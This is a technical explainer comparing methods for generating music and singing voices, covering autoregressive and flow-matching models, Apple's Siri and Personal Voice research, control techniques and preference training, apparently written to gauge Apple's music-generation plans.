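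### Predicting tokens in order

The main alternative to diffusion and flow matching is autoregressive generation, which treats music like text. An autoregressive model generates a sequence in order, with each part depending on the parts before it. It usually works with tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, rather than continuous values.

MusicGen is the standard historical example. Its codec, an autoencoder that produces tokens, divides each second of sound into 50 frames and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token identifies one entry in a table of 2,048 entries. The first identifies the entry closest to the frame, the second identifies the best correction for the remaining error, and the third and fourth correct what is left after that. This produces 200 tokens per second of music, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip.

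Predicting the tokens one at a time would take one step per token. MusicGen predicts four tokens per step, one from each table. Each table runs one frame behind the table before it, so the model has already chosen a token when it picks the one that corrects it. This reduces the total to 1,503 steps. Each step still has to wait for the one before it, so the steps can't run at the same time, even with more processors.

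An autoregressive model needs more steps to generate longer music, unlike a diffusion model. A wrong token also stays in the sequence and influences everything after it, whereas a diffusion model can revise the whole piece at every step. But an autoregressive model can continue an existing recording naturally, and it can stop whenever the music ends.

Two models from 2026, HeartMuLa and LeVo 2, still use this approach. HeartMuLa, which is open, predicts tokens to make songs of up to six minutes in 48,000-hertz stereo. Among the systems that generate with flow matching alone, Stable Audio 3 makes instrumental tracks of up to 6 minutes 20 seconds, and WanSong makes whole songs with separate tracks for the vocals and the accompaniment. *MusicFlux* (2026) describes a newer flow-matching model for generating, editing and restoring music, and compares it with Stable Audio 3 as the state of the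 art. Suno and Udio have not disclosed how their models work.

### One model to plan and another to render

In many recent song generators, a language model writes a plan for the song, and a diffusion or flow-matching model turns that plan into sound.

In ACE-Step 1.5, the language model turns the user's request into a tempo, a key, a duration and a structure. It then writes five tokens for each second of music, so a three-minute song takes 900 tokens, compared with 36,000 at MusicGen's rate. A transformer with about two billion parameters uses this outline, the description and the lyrics to fill in the latent at 25 frames a second. *MusicLayout* classes the system as a hybrid for this reason.

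The division suits both models. A language model can make decisions about the whole song, such as where the chorus returns, in a short sequence. The exact sound of a guitar takes thousands of numbers a second, which a diffusion model can produce in parallel. The results are competitive with commercial services. In blind comparisons, Gong and colleagues found that listeners placed ACE-Step 1.5 between versions 4.5 and 5 of Suno, although Suno has since released version 6.

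The plan differs between models. Qwen-Music writes a melody before the rest of the song, and it can also make a cover version using the melody of an existing song. YuE2, which appeared in September 2026, writes a score that the user can edit. This is perhaps the most useful kind of plan for producers, because they could correct a note before the renderer turns the score into audio.

The weakness of the design is the handover between the models. Developers usually train the renderer on plans extracted from real recordings, which contain no planning mistakes. In use, the renderer receives plans from the language model that do contain mistakes. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe one remedy, training the renderer on imperfect plans as well. A second model also takes up memory, which is scarcer on a phone than in a data centre.

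*DiffRhythm 2* (2025) is an intermediate design with no separate planner. It generates a song in blocks, using flow matching within each block and basing each block on the earlier ones, as an autoregressive model would. Its latent has only five frames a second, which keeps the sequence short enough to handle even for a long song.

### Which method works best?

Most comparisons between music generators can't isolate the effect of the generation method, because the systems also differ in their training recordings, size and autoencoders. Tal and colleagues removed most of these differences by training an autoregressive model and a flow-matching model on the same roughly 20,000 hours of licensed music, with the same autoencoder and nearly the same 400-million-parameter transformer. The autoregressive model worked with the autoencoder's tokens, and the flow-matching model worked with the continuous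 numbers from which the autoencoder makes those tokens.

Neither method won overall:

| Test by Tal and colleagues | Autoregressive | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Audio Distance at 25 frames a second (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| The same at 50 frames a second | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| The same at 100 frames a second | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Match to requested chords, with melody and drums also given (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.33 |
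| Match to requested melody, with chords and drums also given (higher is better) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Smoothness of the joins around a replaced passage (listeners' rating out of 10) | 7.57 | 8.11 |
| Fit of the replaced passage with the rest (listeners' rating out of 10) | 7.22 | 7.93 |

The difference in general quality was very small. The autoregressive model followed chords and melodies more closely, while the flow-matching model was better at replacing five seconds in the middle of a recording. For comparison, listeners gave the untouched originals about 8.8 on both editing questions.

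Speed depended on how many clips the computer made at once. With 256 ten-second clips in a batch, the autoregressive model produced 6.5 clips a second, and the flow-matching model with 50 steps produced about 3.5. The autoregressive model was faster only when the batch had roughly 64 or more clips and the clips were no longer than 20 seconds; otherwise, flow matching was faster. A busy online service can fill large batches with requests from many users, but an app that runs on one person's Mac or iPhone usually can't, so flow matching would suit it better.

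However, flow matching's quality fell when it used fewer steps to run faster. At 25 frames a second, its Fréchet Audio Distance was 0.45 with 200 Euler steps, 0.74 with 50, 0.99 with 25 and 4.16 with 10. (The 0.42 in the table came from a method that adjusts its step size as it goes.) The result with 10 steps was poor, much as one step failed in the example with a single number.

This is also the most dated part of the comparison, because Tal and colleagues did not test distilled models. Evans and colleagues report that Stable Audio 3 makes more than six minutes of music in 8 steps, which takes under two seconds on a data-centre processor, and that distillation and the training after it improved the quality. Their small model makes up to two minutes of music and runs on a MacBook Pro. Tal and colleagues also used only one size of transformer and mostly ten-second clips, so their results may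 not apply to full songs, where a plan is more useful.

The editing result is probably the most relevant to Apple. A producer replacing two bars in Logic Pro needs inaudible joins, and flow matching was better at making them. But the autoregressive model was better with chords and melodies, which favors it for tasks like adding a bass part that has to follow the song's harmony. Apple could combine the methods, even though its reported emphasis is on diffusion and flow matching. A team hiring a rendering specialist may already have a language model to write the plan, or may intend to use one from elsewhere in the company.

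## How does a model produce a voice, and what has Apple achieved?

Apple has released a system that generates expressive speech on the iPhone, and three of its researchers worked on a flow-matching model that adds speech and sound effects to silent video. Apple has not presented either as a singing model. Singing uses the same vocal sounds as speech but allows much less freedom in pitch and timing, so only part of this work would carry over to songs.

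### From text to speech

English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation, as "though", "through" and "tough" show. Many speech systems therefore start by converting text into phonemes, the distinct units of sound in a language. "Hat" has three, one each for h, a and t.

Phonemes specify the words but not how they are spoken, so a model also needs the length, pitch and loudness of each phoneme. It can predict these from the text or take them from the user. It needs a description of the speaker too, which can be a label for one of the people in the training recordings or a vector calculated from a new recording.

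Personal Voice, which Apple introduced in 2023, has a traditional three-stage design, according to an Apple research article. A text processor converts the text into phonemes. An acoustic model then predicts the duration, pitch and energy of each phoneme and produces a mel spectrogram, which spaces frequencies roughly as people hear them. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

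Predicted durations help prevent timing mistakes such as skipped words. Suppose a model works at 25 frames a second, so each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, and it predicts 120 milliseconds for the vowel in "hat". The program copies the vowel's description into three frames before the network produces the spectrogram. Each frame then corresponds to a specific phoneme, so the network doesn't have to keep track of its position in the text.

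Many newer systems instead use a language model that predicts speech tokens one after another from the text. The rhythm and intonation follow from the tokens it picks. The result can sound livelier, but the basic design provides no direct control over how long a vowel lasts, which a singing model needs and an assistant rarely does.

### What singing adds

Speakers choose their own pitch, while singers have to follow a melody. In MIDI, each note has a number m, which corresponds to a frequency in the usual tuning:

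frequency = 440 × 2^((m − 69) / 12) hertz

Note 69 is the A at 440 hertz, and note 70, the next key on the piano, is at about 466. A singing voice that holds 453 hertz is halfway between the two and sounds out of tune, but nobody would notice this in speech.

When a word lasts longer in a song than in speech, the vowel takes up most of the extra time. Suppose someone says "hat" in 250 milliseconds, with 60 for the h, 120 for the vowel and 70 for the t. A songwriter gives the word two beats at 120 beats a minute, which is one second. The singer can't stretch every phoneme fourfold, because a t has no sound to hold. If the consonants keep their length, the vowel lasts 870 milliseconds, more than seven times as long as in speech. Singers also tend to put the vowel on the beat, so the h has to start slightly before it. When one syllable covers several notes, the pitch has to change within the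 vowel, without a new consonant.

*SoulX-Singer* (2026) describes a model that can take its melody in two forms. A written score gives the pitch and length of each note and leaves the model to add the slides and vibrato. A melody from a recording can already include those details but is harder to edit. The researchers criticise two earlier systems that worked only from a melody for not letting users set the length of individual notes.

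When a model sings, accurate words, a natural sound and a faithful melody often compete, according to *YingMusic-Singer* (2025), which describes a model that can also change the lyrics of an existing vocal. One reason is that vowels become harder to tell apart on high notes, even when a person is singing.

The voice also has to fit the accompaniment. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that a song generator must coordinate the words, the singing and the instruments across all of a song's sections. A developer can generate the voice alone from a score and mix it with the backing later, which gives a producer a clean vocal track, but then the voice's phrasing can't respond to the drums. A model that generates everything together can make the parts fit each other, but producers can edit them easily only if it outputs separate tracks, as WanSong does.

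A vocoder designed for speech can spoil a long note even when the melody is right. Three Apple researchers studied this in *Mel Spectrogram Inversion with Stable Pitch*. A mel spectrogram records how strong each band of frequencies is but not the phase (where each wave is in its cycle), so the vocoder has to work that out. At the settings they used, a 440-hertz note completes about 2.55 cycles between frames, so its phase changes from one frame to the next. Small errors in working out the phase make a steady note waver.

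The advance of 2.55 cycles, however, stays the same throughout the note. The researchers trained a network to predict this advance and then summed it frame by frame. On a measure of pitch error that they devised, their vocoder improved on existing ones by 60% for single notes and 10% for chords. They tested it on an electric piano, an organ, strings and a guitar, but not on singing, where vibrato keeps changing the pitch.

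### Imitating a particular voice

Developers can make a model imitate someone's voice by training it further on that person's recordings, as Apple does for Personal Voice. They can also give a trained model a short reference recording as part of its conditioning. Researchers call this method zero-shot because the model isn't trained on the new voice.

One way to train a model for zero-shot imitation is to use pairs of clips from the same speaker. The model receives the first clip and the words of the second, and training adjusts it until it can reproduce the second. The first clip contains different words, so it helps only with what the two clips have in common, such as the tone of the voice, the accent and perhaps the echo of the room. After training on enough speakers, the model can imitate someone who was not in the training data.

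The codes that many speech models produce make this easier. *AURA* (2026) notes that in speech codecs the first codes for each frame mainly capture the content, while later ones capture finer details such as the speaker's characteristics. The separation is only partial, but the text can still largely determine the early codes, and the reference recording can largely determine the later ones. The method also works for singing. Given lyrics, a melody and a reference recording, *YingMusic-Singer* sings the new song in the reference voice.

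A recording of someone's voice doesn't prove that they agreed to have it imitated. Someone could take a few seconds of speech from an interview, or use a tool such as Logic Pro's Stem Splitter to separate the vocal from a released song. A company that offers voice imitation therefore needs to check for consent. It could ask the person to read a random sentence aloud and compare that voice with the recording. This would stop someone who had only old recordings, but not someone who had already copied the voice with another tool. It also wouldn't establish which uses the person had agreed to, since a session singer might accept a demo but not a commercial release.

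Apple (2023) introduced Personal Voice for people at risk of losing their speech, including those recently diagnosed with ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. Consent is fairly straightforward for this purpose. The user reads random prompts aloud for about 15 minutes. Apple had already trained the models on 300 hours of speech from 1,000 people, and the user's device adjusts them to the user's voice overnight.

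The random prompts make it hard to use old recordings of somebody else, so they work as a consent check, whether or not Apple intended this. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reported that other companies' apps must ask permission before using a Personal Voice, and that someone would need control of the device to misuse it.

Apple tested the system by copying the voices of 44 English speakers, using ten minutes of recordings from each. Listeners rated the quality of the synthetic speech at 3.68 out of 5, close to the 3.85 they gave the original recordings. They rated the synthetic speech's similarity to the speaker at 3.8, where 4 meant "somewhat the same". Adjusting the vocoder, which is the final stage, as well as the acoustic model raised the quality rating by 0.43.

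### Siri Expressive Voices

Apple (2026) announced more expressive voices for Siri in June, with settings for expressiveness and pace. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) reported in August that the settings worked with seven American and four British voices. On the iPhone, the settings require a 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max or Air because the speech is generated on the device.

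*Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the system that produces the sound. The researchers focused on making it small because it has to share the phone's memory with a large language model.

Generation starts with that language model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. Its 20 billion parameters stay in the phone's storage until needed, and it uses about 1 billion at a time for speech. It produces speech tokens, one for every 40 milliseconds in the version the researchers tested. Each token is a compact summary of the speech at that moment, without the detail needed to rebuild the sound.

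Three smaller networks add the detail. The first, a streaming encoder, turns each token into a description for the next network. It looks six tokens ahead, or 240 milliseconds, which probably helps because speakers shape each sound partly in preparation for the next. The second, the temporal decoder, runs once per frame and combines the encoder's description with an average of the previous frame's codes, which helps keep the voice continuous.

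The last of the three, the depth decoder, produces six codes for the frame, one after another. Like the four tokens per frame in MusicGen's codec, each code corrects the error that the earlier ones left. A codec's decoder can then turn the codes into a waveform.

Running a network six times per frame could easily become the slowest part of generating speech. *RVQ Position Aware Speculative Decoding for On Device Text to Speech* (2026) describes this difficulty in another speech model, Qwen3-TTS, which must produce 200 codes one by one for each second of audio, compared with 150 for Apple's research version. Hwang and colleagues kept the depth decoder small by giving it only two layers and using the same parameters for all six codes. Predicting all six at once takes fewer steps but gave much worse results.

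This design is autoregressive, although the paper's title includes the words "Diffusion Transformers". It predicts codes in order, both within a frame and from one frame to the next, and never starts from noise. It borrows a conditioning method from diffusion transformers, which rescale and shift the values inside each layer according to the noise level. Apple's decoders do this according to the encoder's description and the position of the current code. This matched the quality of cross-attention, and training ran 1.36 times as fast.

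The borrowed diffusion-style conditioning added little to the system's accuracy. When the researchers added features one at a time, looking ahead cut the prediction error from 5.86 to 4.09, the shared depth decoder cut it to 3.34, and the conditioning cut it to 3.28. Siri's new voices are therefore good evidence that Apple can ship neural audio, but little evidence that it has experience with the diffusion and flow-matching methods in RuntimeWire's report.

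On the phone, each step takes about 10 milliseconds and produces 160 milliseconds of audio, which is about 16 times faster than real time. Peak memory use is about 21 megabytes, and the files take up 329 megabytes of storage. These figures are for the version Apple shipped, which is further compressed and has a different frame rate and number of codes. They leave out the language model, so they don't measure how fast the whole system generates speech.

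Memory use also stays the same however long Siri speaks, because the networks look back over a fixed window, about five seconds in the research version. On a data-centre processor, that version used 1.13 gigabytes for both 20 and 320 seconds of audio, while a conventional transformer's memory use rose from 1.78 gigabytes to 33.44. The transformer was three times as fast on the 20-second clip, though, so Apple's design has the advantage mainly when memory is scarce or the audio is long.

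In a test of five voices, listeners gave the new system 4.15 out of 5 overall, against 3.87 for Apple's previous one. For conversational speech, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 noticeable, so these are substantial gains. But Apple ran the test itself, compared the voices only with its older system, and did not report the number of listeners. The ratings also cover the whole system, including the language model, which belongs to a family that Apple built in collaboration with Google.

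Apple and Tel Aviv University have tried another way to speed up autoregressive speech generation, according to AppleInsider. A small draft model proposes tokens, and a larger model checks them in parallel. A strict check rejects any token that differs from the larger model's choice, even if the two would sound almost the same, so the researchers group similar-sounding tokens and check the group instead.

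### Speech and sound effects from silent video

Flow matching does feature in other research involving Apple. *VSSFlow* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that produces sound for silent video. It can generate a bark from a clip of a barking dog, or speech in time with the lips from a clip of someone talking and a transcript. Three of the ten authors work at Apple. The other seven, including the three joint first authors, are at Renmin University of China, so the paper is weaker evidence of Apple's own skills than the Siri paper.

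The model generates a latent with 25 frames a second and 64 numbers per frame. It receives some of its conditioning frame by frame, including phonemes, lip movements and the timing of visible events. It receives a general description of the scene through cross-attention. In the researchers' tests, information with exact timing worked better when supplied frame by frame, while the scene description worked better through cross-attention. A melody also has exact timing, so a singing version could probably receive it frame by frame.

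About 182,000 of the training clips were for sound effects, and another 162,000 were for speech. The speech clips came from chemistry lectures, a collection of short utterances by 33 speakers, and BBC television. The model trained on at most ten seconds of each clip, so the total was under 1,000 hours, a small fraction of the music that Tal and colleagues used.

The largest version of VSSFlow did well against specialised models, but it didn't win every test:

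| Test | VSSFlow | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound effects: Fréchet Audio Distance (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.49 (Frieren) |
| Sound effects: timing error (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.85 (Frieren) |
| Lecture speech: word error rate | 9.2% | 16.3% (StyleDubber) |
| Short utterances: word error rate | 16.2% | 10.9% (StyleDubber) |
| Lecture speech: predicted naturalness out of 5 | 3.31 | 3.87 (EmoDubber) |

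MMAudio, a larger model with extra training data, had a timing error of only 0.45 and beat VSSFlow on most measures of sound effects. The vocoder probably explains the low score for naturalness. Real lecture recordings scored 4.19, but only 3.19 after the researchers converted them to spectrograms and back.

Earlier researchers had suggested that training one model on both speech and sound effects would make it worse at each. Cheng and colleagues trained a joint model and two single-task models, and found that the joint model matched the quality of the other two at the same stage of training. In an older summary on Apple's research site, they claimed that the model benefits from joint training, but the experiment in the current paper supports only the claim that joint training doesn't reduce quality. Equal quality is still useful, because one model takes up less storage than two.

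The researchers then trained the model briefly to produce speech and background sound together, using examples made by adding speech to unrelated sounds at random times. On a test with animated films, its word error rate was 19.4%, compared with 26.0% for the best combination of separate models. A voice over background noise resembles a singer over a backing track, but a singer and a backing track have to share a beat and a key, and examples with randomly placed speech don't train a model to match the two.

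### From speech to singing

Siri's voice system already does several things a singing model must do. It pronounces words clearly, keeps a voice continuous over long passages and fits on a phone. It also divides the work between planning and rendering, much as ACE-Step 1.5 does.

Most obviously, Apple's speech system lacks a way to follow a melody. Users can change Siri's pace and expressiveness, but neither setting controls the pitch or length of individual syllables. *Adapting Speech Language Model to Singing Voice Synthesis* (2025) describes one solution, in which a language model originally built for speech predicts codes for the singing and a flow-matching model refines them, with the pitch as an additional input. Apple could combine its existing speech system with flow matching in the same way. There is no evidence that it plans to, but such a plan could explain why one vacancy covers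 both voice synthesis and flow matching.

Sound quality would also have to improve. A recording can contain frequencies only up to half its sample rate. Apple's research version for Siri has a sample rate of 24,000 hertz, which allows frequencies up to 12,000 hertz. VSSFlow's rate is 16,000 hertz, which allows frequencies up to 8,000. Speech remains clear within those limits, but a vocal would sound dull next to instruments recorded at 44,100 or 48,000 hertz. VSSFlow also uses HiFi-GAN, one of the speech vocoders that Apple's researchers found unsteady on long notes. Their own vocoder might help if it works as well on voices as it does on instruments.

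Apple's experience with speech and with music seems to be in different groups. Two of the people Apple credits for Personal Voice also co-wrote the Siri paper, which suggests some continuity in its speech research. The music vocoder paper's three authors are all different people. Published papers are an imperfect guide to how a company works, but the London team would probably have to draw on colleagues elsewhere or hire its own voice specialists.

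Apple could very likely build a model that sings recognisable words to a given tune, since smaller research projects have done so. It is much less certain that the singing would be good enough for a released song. Apple's listening tests covered assistant replies, conversation and directions, so nobody outside the company knows how its methods handle a held high note or a chorus over loud drums.

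The training recordings may be harder to obtain than the model. Hwang and colleagues used "internally recorded voice assistant interactions", which are unlikely to include many long notes or wide leaps in pitch. Apple could pay singers to record from written scores, which would provide clean vocals and exact notes, but it would need many singers to cover different styles and languages. It could also separate the vocals from existing songs. These would be far more varied, but they would contain traces of the instruments, and Apple would need to settle whether it could use the recordings.

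## How can a music model be steered, and how is its output judged?

A text prompt describes a piece as a whole, so it gives a musician little control over any particular bar. A producer who asks for "a warm bass line in A minor" has not specified which note goes under the second chord or where the bass should rest while the singer breathes. Describing these details in words could take longer than playing the part. Modrzejewski and colleagues note a similar problem with a song's form, where the user can request a chorus in words but has little say in when it starts.

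Developers can give musicians more precise control by training a model to accept chords, melodies or existing tracks, by attaching a small network to a finished model, or by correcting the output while the model generates it. Apple's researchers published work on the third method in 2023.

### Chords, melodies and existing tracks

A chord sequence changes over time, so the model has to receive it frame by frame. *LiLAC* (Baker and Nistal, 2025) describes each frame with 12 numbers, one for each pitch class. The root of the chord gets a 2, its other notes get a 1, and everything else gets a 0. For C major, C gets a 2, and E and G each get a 1. At about 12 frames a second, a two-second chord fills roughly 23 identical frames. A chromagram is more detailed. It records how much energy a recording has in each pitch class at each moment, so it captures the melody and some of the instrument's character.

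Training a new generator for every kind of control would be expensive. ControlNet, a method from image generation, adds a control to a finished model instead. Engineers freeze the original network, copy its encoding layers, and train only the copy, which receives the control signal along with the noisy latent. The two are then added together at each layer:

output = F(x) + Z(G(x̂))

F is the frozen layer and G is its trainable copy. The copy's input, x̂, includes the control signal. Z is a small layer whose parameters all start at zero, so at first the copy contributes nothing and the model generates exactly as before. The copy's influence grows only as training adjusts Z.

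ControlNet's copy of part of the model takes up a lot of memory. Baker and Nistal worked with the model from *Diff-A-Riff* (2024), which generates one instrument's part to fit an existing mix and has 432 million parameters. ControlNet added 165 million parameters for a single control. LiLAC avoids the copy by passing the signal through the original frozen layers a second time, with small trainable layers around them. Its lightest version adds only 32 million parameters. Each control took two days to train on one graphics card.

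| Version of Diff-A-Riff | Added parameters | Error in the requested notes (lower is better) | Fit with the chords (listeners, out of 100) | Audio quality (listeners, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | none | 0.17 | 12.5 | not tested |
| ControlNet | 165 million | 0.052 | 66.5 | 56.4 |
| LiLAC, lightest | 32 million | 0.057 | 65.9 | 60.6 |
| LiLAC, fullest | 64 million | 0.055 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
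| Real recording | none | none | 82.3 | 61.5 |

The second pass adds computation, so the saving is mainly in memory. When Baker and Nistal tried a version without the second pass, the error in the notes rose to 0.070.

The researchers also tested what happens when two instructions conflict, such as a request for one instrument's sound with a chromagram from another. The model mostly followed the chromagram, so its notes stayed accurate, but the similarity to the requested sound fell from 0.67 to 0.55. When the model was given chord symbols instead, the similarity to the requested sound barely changed, but the error in the notes rose from 0.14 to 0.20. A producer who wants a free choice of instrument is therefore better off giving the model a chord chart, though the notes will be less accurate.

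Existing tracks can also guide the model. Adobe's stem generator, described by Wu and colleagues, can take a mix of finished tracks as an extra input and add parts to it. To keep the new parts in time with each other, the researchers added the same noise to all the stems from a song during training. The network uses this shared noise to recognize which stems belong together, so during generation every new stem starts from the same random noise.

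Generating three stems of a six-stem mix and then adding the other three took 4.2 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds for generating all six one at a time. The Fréchet Audio Distance was also slightly better, at 1.92 against 2.09. A user can mark when each stem should play or stay silent, and the output scored 99.4% for matching those marks, though adding this feature made the audio somewhat less clean. All these figures are automatic measurements, and Wu and colleagues did not run a listening test.

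### Apple's guidance gradients

In *Controllable Music Production with Diffusion Models and Guidance Gradients* (2023), Levy, Di Giorgi and three other Apple researchers steered diffusion models only during sampling, so a new task needed no further training. They presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

The method relies on the fact that a diffusion model can estimate the clean result at every step. Suppose a producer wants to replace two bars in the middle of a recording. For a model that works on latents, one step goes as follows:

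1. The network predicts the noise ê, which gives an estimate of the clean latent, ĥ = (xₜ − sₜê) / aₜ.
2. The decoder D turns the estimate into sound.
3. The program compares this sound with the existing recording r, but only outside the two bars. The error is L = ‖m(D(ĥ) − r)‖², where m is 1 in the parts to keep and 0 in the gap.
4. The program calculates the gradient of L, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in each number of xₜ.
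5. It moves xₜ a little in the direction that reduces the error, xₜ − ρ∇L, and carries on with the ordinary sampling step. The value ρ sets the strength of the correction.

The error doesn't measure anything inside the gap, but the correction still affects the gap because the network has learned which sounds go together. For example, suppose a latent has only two numbers, and in every training recording both are +1 or both are −1, with equal probability. The first number is known to be +1, and the model has to fill in the second.

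Halfway along a flow-matching path, the best estimate of both clean numbers is tanh(2(y₁ + y₂)). If y₁ is 0.2 and y₂ is −0.4, the estimate is −0.38, but the known number is 1. The squared error is (1 + 0.38)², or about 1.90, and its gradient is −4.72 for both y₁ and y₂. With ρ at 0.1, both values rise by 0.47, and the new estimate is 0.90. This step uses only the error in the known number, but it also corrects the estimate of the missing one.

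The same procedure covers most of the tasks in Apple's paper. To continue a recording, the program keeps the beginning and generates the rest. To join two songs, it keeps the end of one and the start of the other and generates the transition. The researchers also regenerated passages within existing recordings. For restyling, they replaced the comparison with a measure from another network, such as a classifier, so that the gradient pushed the sound towards a chosen class or the character of a reference. They could also combine the two kinds of error.

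The paper showed that this works for stereo music at 44,100 measurements a second, the rate used on CDs. On Apple's page for the paper, Levy and colleagues published samples for 15 prompts from three models: one that worked on latents, one that worked directly on waveforms, and an earlier system, CQTDiff, for comparison. They chose the samples at random, so they are more trustworthy than a selection of the best ones, but samples alone don't measure how often the method succeeds.

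One important weakness of the method is that the early corrections, which affect the broad features of the music, depend on poor estimates of the clean result. *DITTO* (2024) raises this objection to guidance methods, including Apple's, and proposes searching for a better starting noise instead. The program generates a complete clip, measures how far it is from the target, and calculates how to change the noise it began with. This uses the real output rather than an estimate, but every adjustment requires another complete run.

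The other weakness is the cost of calculating the gradient back through the decoder. Novack, Zukowski and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Resource Guidance for Controllable Latent Audio Diffusion*, avoided this by training small networks to read the beat, pitch or loudness directly from the latent. Each has about 7 million parameters and took around four hours to train. They applied guidance in only the first fifth of the steps, and compared their method with guidance through the decoder on clips of about 48 seconds:

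| Control and method | Time | Graphics memory | Following the control (listeners' rating) | Audio quality (listeners' rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 11.3 s | 5.5 GB | not tested | not tested |
| Beats, through the decoder | 150.1 s | 30.4 GB | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Beats, small network | 17.6 s | 5.6 GB | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Pitch, through the decoder | 173.1 s | 35.6 GB | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Pitch, small network | 17.7 s | 5.7 GB | 4.3 | 3.3 |
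| Loudness, through the decoder | 103.0 s | 26.3 GB | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Loudness, small network | 17.5 s | 5.6 GB | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Guidance through the decoder would be impractical on phones and most laptops. The small networks use hardly more memory than ordinary generation, and listeners thought the music followed the controls at least as well, although the audio quality was lower for pitch control. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) describes an even smaller control, with about 125,000 parameters.

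Models no longer need guidance to fill gaps or extend recordings. Stable Audio 3 learns both tasks during training, and *MusicFlux* describes adding the surrounding audio to the internal values of every transformer block. A team starting today would probably train a model for these common edits and use guidance for unusual requests. Modrzejewski and colleagues found no study that compared the main methods of control under the same conditions, so the choice still depends on the product.

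The 2023 paper is more relevant to the London vacancy than Siri's new voices are. It shows that Apple had people applying diffusion models to music production three years before RuntimeWire's story, and that they were working on editing recordings as well as making new ones. One of the paper's tasks, joining two songs, resembles what AutoMix does. Apple released AutoMix two years later, but there is no evidence that it uses the paper's method. The paper also doesn't establish that its authors belong to the team now hiring.

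### Training on preferences

A model can follow every chord it receives and still make dull music. Preference alignment, the likelier meaning of "alignment" in RuntimeWire's list, is meant to improve this. It needs a reward r(x, c), a number from listeners or an automatic judge that scores clip x for prompt c. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

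KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the original's. It is calculated by averaging, over clips from the new model, the logarithm of each clip's new probability divided by its original one. A clip that is now twice as likely contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Without this penalty, the model could lose most of what it had learned and produce only the few kinds of clip that score best. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

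Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no separate reward during training. It uses pairs of clips for the same prompt, one preferred (x⁺) and one rejected (x⁻), and minimises:

loss = −log σ(β log[p(x⁺) / p₀(x⁺)] − β log[p(x⁻) / p₀(x⁻)])

Here p is the probability the new model assigns to a clip, p₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred clip gains probability relative to the rejected one.

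Language models can calculate these probabilities directly, but diffusion models can't. Researchers therefore use the training error as a substitute, since a model that predicts a clip's noise accurately has, roughly speaking, made that clip more likely. Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FlowDPO*, use a version for flow matching. For each clip, d is the new model's squared error in predicting the velocity, minus the original model's error:

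loss = −log σ(−β[d(x⁺) − d(x⁻)])

Before training, both values of d are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Ziv and colleagues set β to 2,000, so small changes in d have a large effect on the loss. If the error falls by 0.0005 on the preferred clip and rises by 0.0005 on the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.13. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better music, because the loss also falls when the error rises on both clips, as long as it rises more on the rejected one.

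Ziv and colleagues, who work at Meta and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, chose the pairs using automatic scores. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and scored them for match to the text, production quality, and musical consistency. They kept a pair only if one clip beat the other by a wide margin on one score and by a smaller margin on the other two. They tuned two models on the resulting 90,000 pairs, then asked people to compare clips for 100 prompts, with five judgments on each. Listeners preferred the larger tuned model to its original version, MelodyFlow, and the researchers report gains in audio quality, musicality, and match to the text.

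The automatic measurements were much less consistent:

| Measurement by Ziv and colleagues | MelodyFlow | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted production quality (higher is better) | 7.13 | 8.26 |
| Predicted enjoyment (higher is better) | 6.69 | 7.72 |
| Automatic match to the text (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Variation in tempo (lower is steadier) | 8.01 | 6.11 |
| Fréchet Audio Distance (lower is better) | 4.96 | 11.26 |

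The tuned model's Fréchet Audio Distance more than doubled, even though listeners preferred its output. Tuning may have made its clips sound cleaner than the reference recordings, and so less like them. It may also have made the clips more like one another, which listeners would be unlikely to notice because they heard only two at a time.

### When one judge supplies both the reward and the score

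The listening test is better evidence of improvement than the large gain in predicted production quality. That gain is weak evidence because the network that predicted quality also helped choose the training pairs. Training pushed the model towards whatever that network scores highly, including its mistakes, so the score would probably have risen even if listeners had heard no difference.

Ziv and colleagues found such a mistake before training. Their measure of musical consistency gave high scores to silence and noise, because both are very consistent, so they set an upper limit on the score to exclude those clips. Without the limit, the model could have learned to produce silence or noise instead of music.

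A model trained on human choices to judge music can also make mistakes. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 17,500 pairs of clips that crowdworkers, visitors to a public comparison site and professional musicians had judged. On 2,035 new pairs, it agreed with people 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right about 97% of the time when its scores for the two clips were far apart, but no better than chance when they were very close.

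The researchers then used this network's score as a reward and searched for starting noise that would raise it, much as DITTO does. With TangoFlux, which began with low scores, the reward rose, and the clips also matched their prompts better and moved closer to a reference set of music. With a small version of Stable Audio Open, which began with higher scores, the reward still rose, but the clips matched their prompts less well and moved further from the reference set. A reward seems most useful for correcting obvious faults, and much less useful once the remaining differences are small.

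Combining several judges makes such errors harder to exploit. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) chose clips for further training using both a learned preference score and a measure of how well each clip matched the text. But once a judge has guided the training in any way, its score is no longer independent evidence, so a developer needs a separate test with people.

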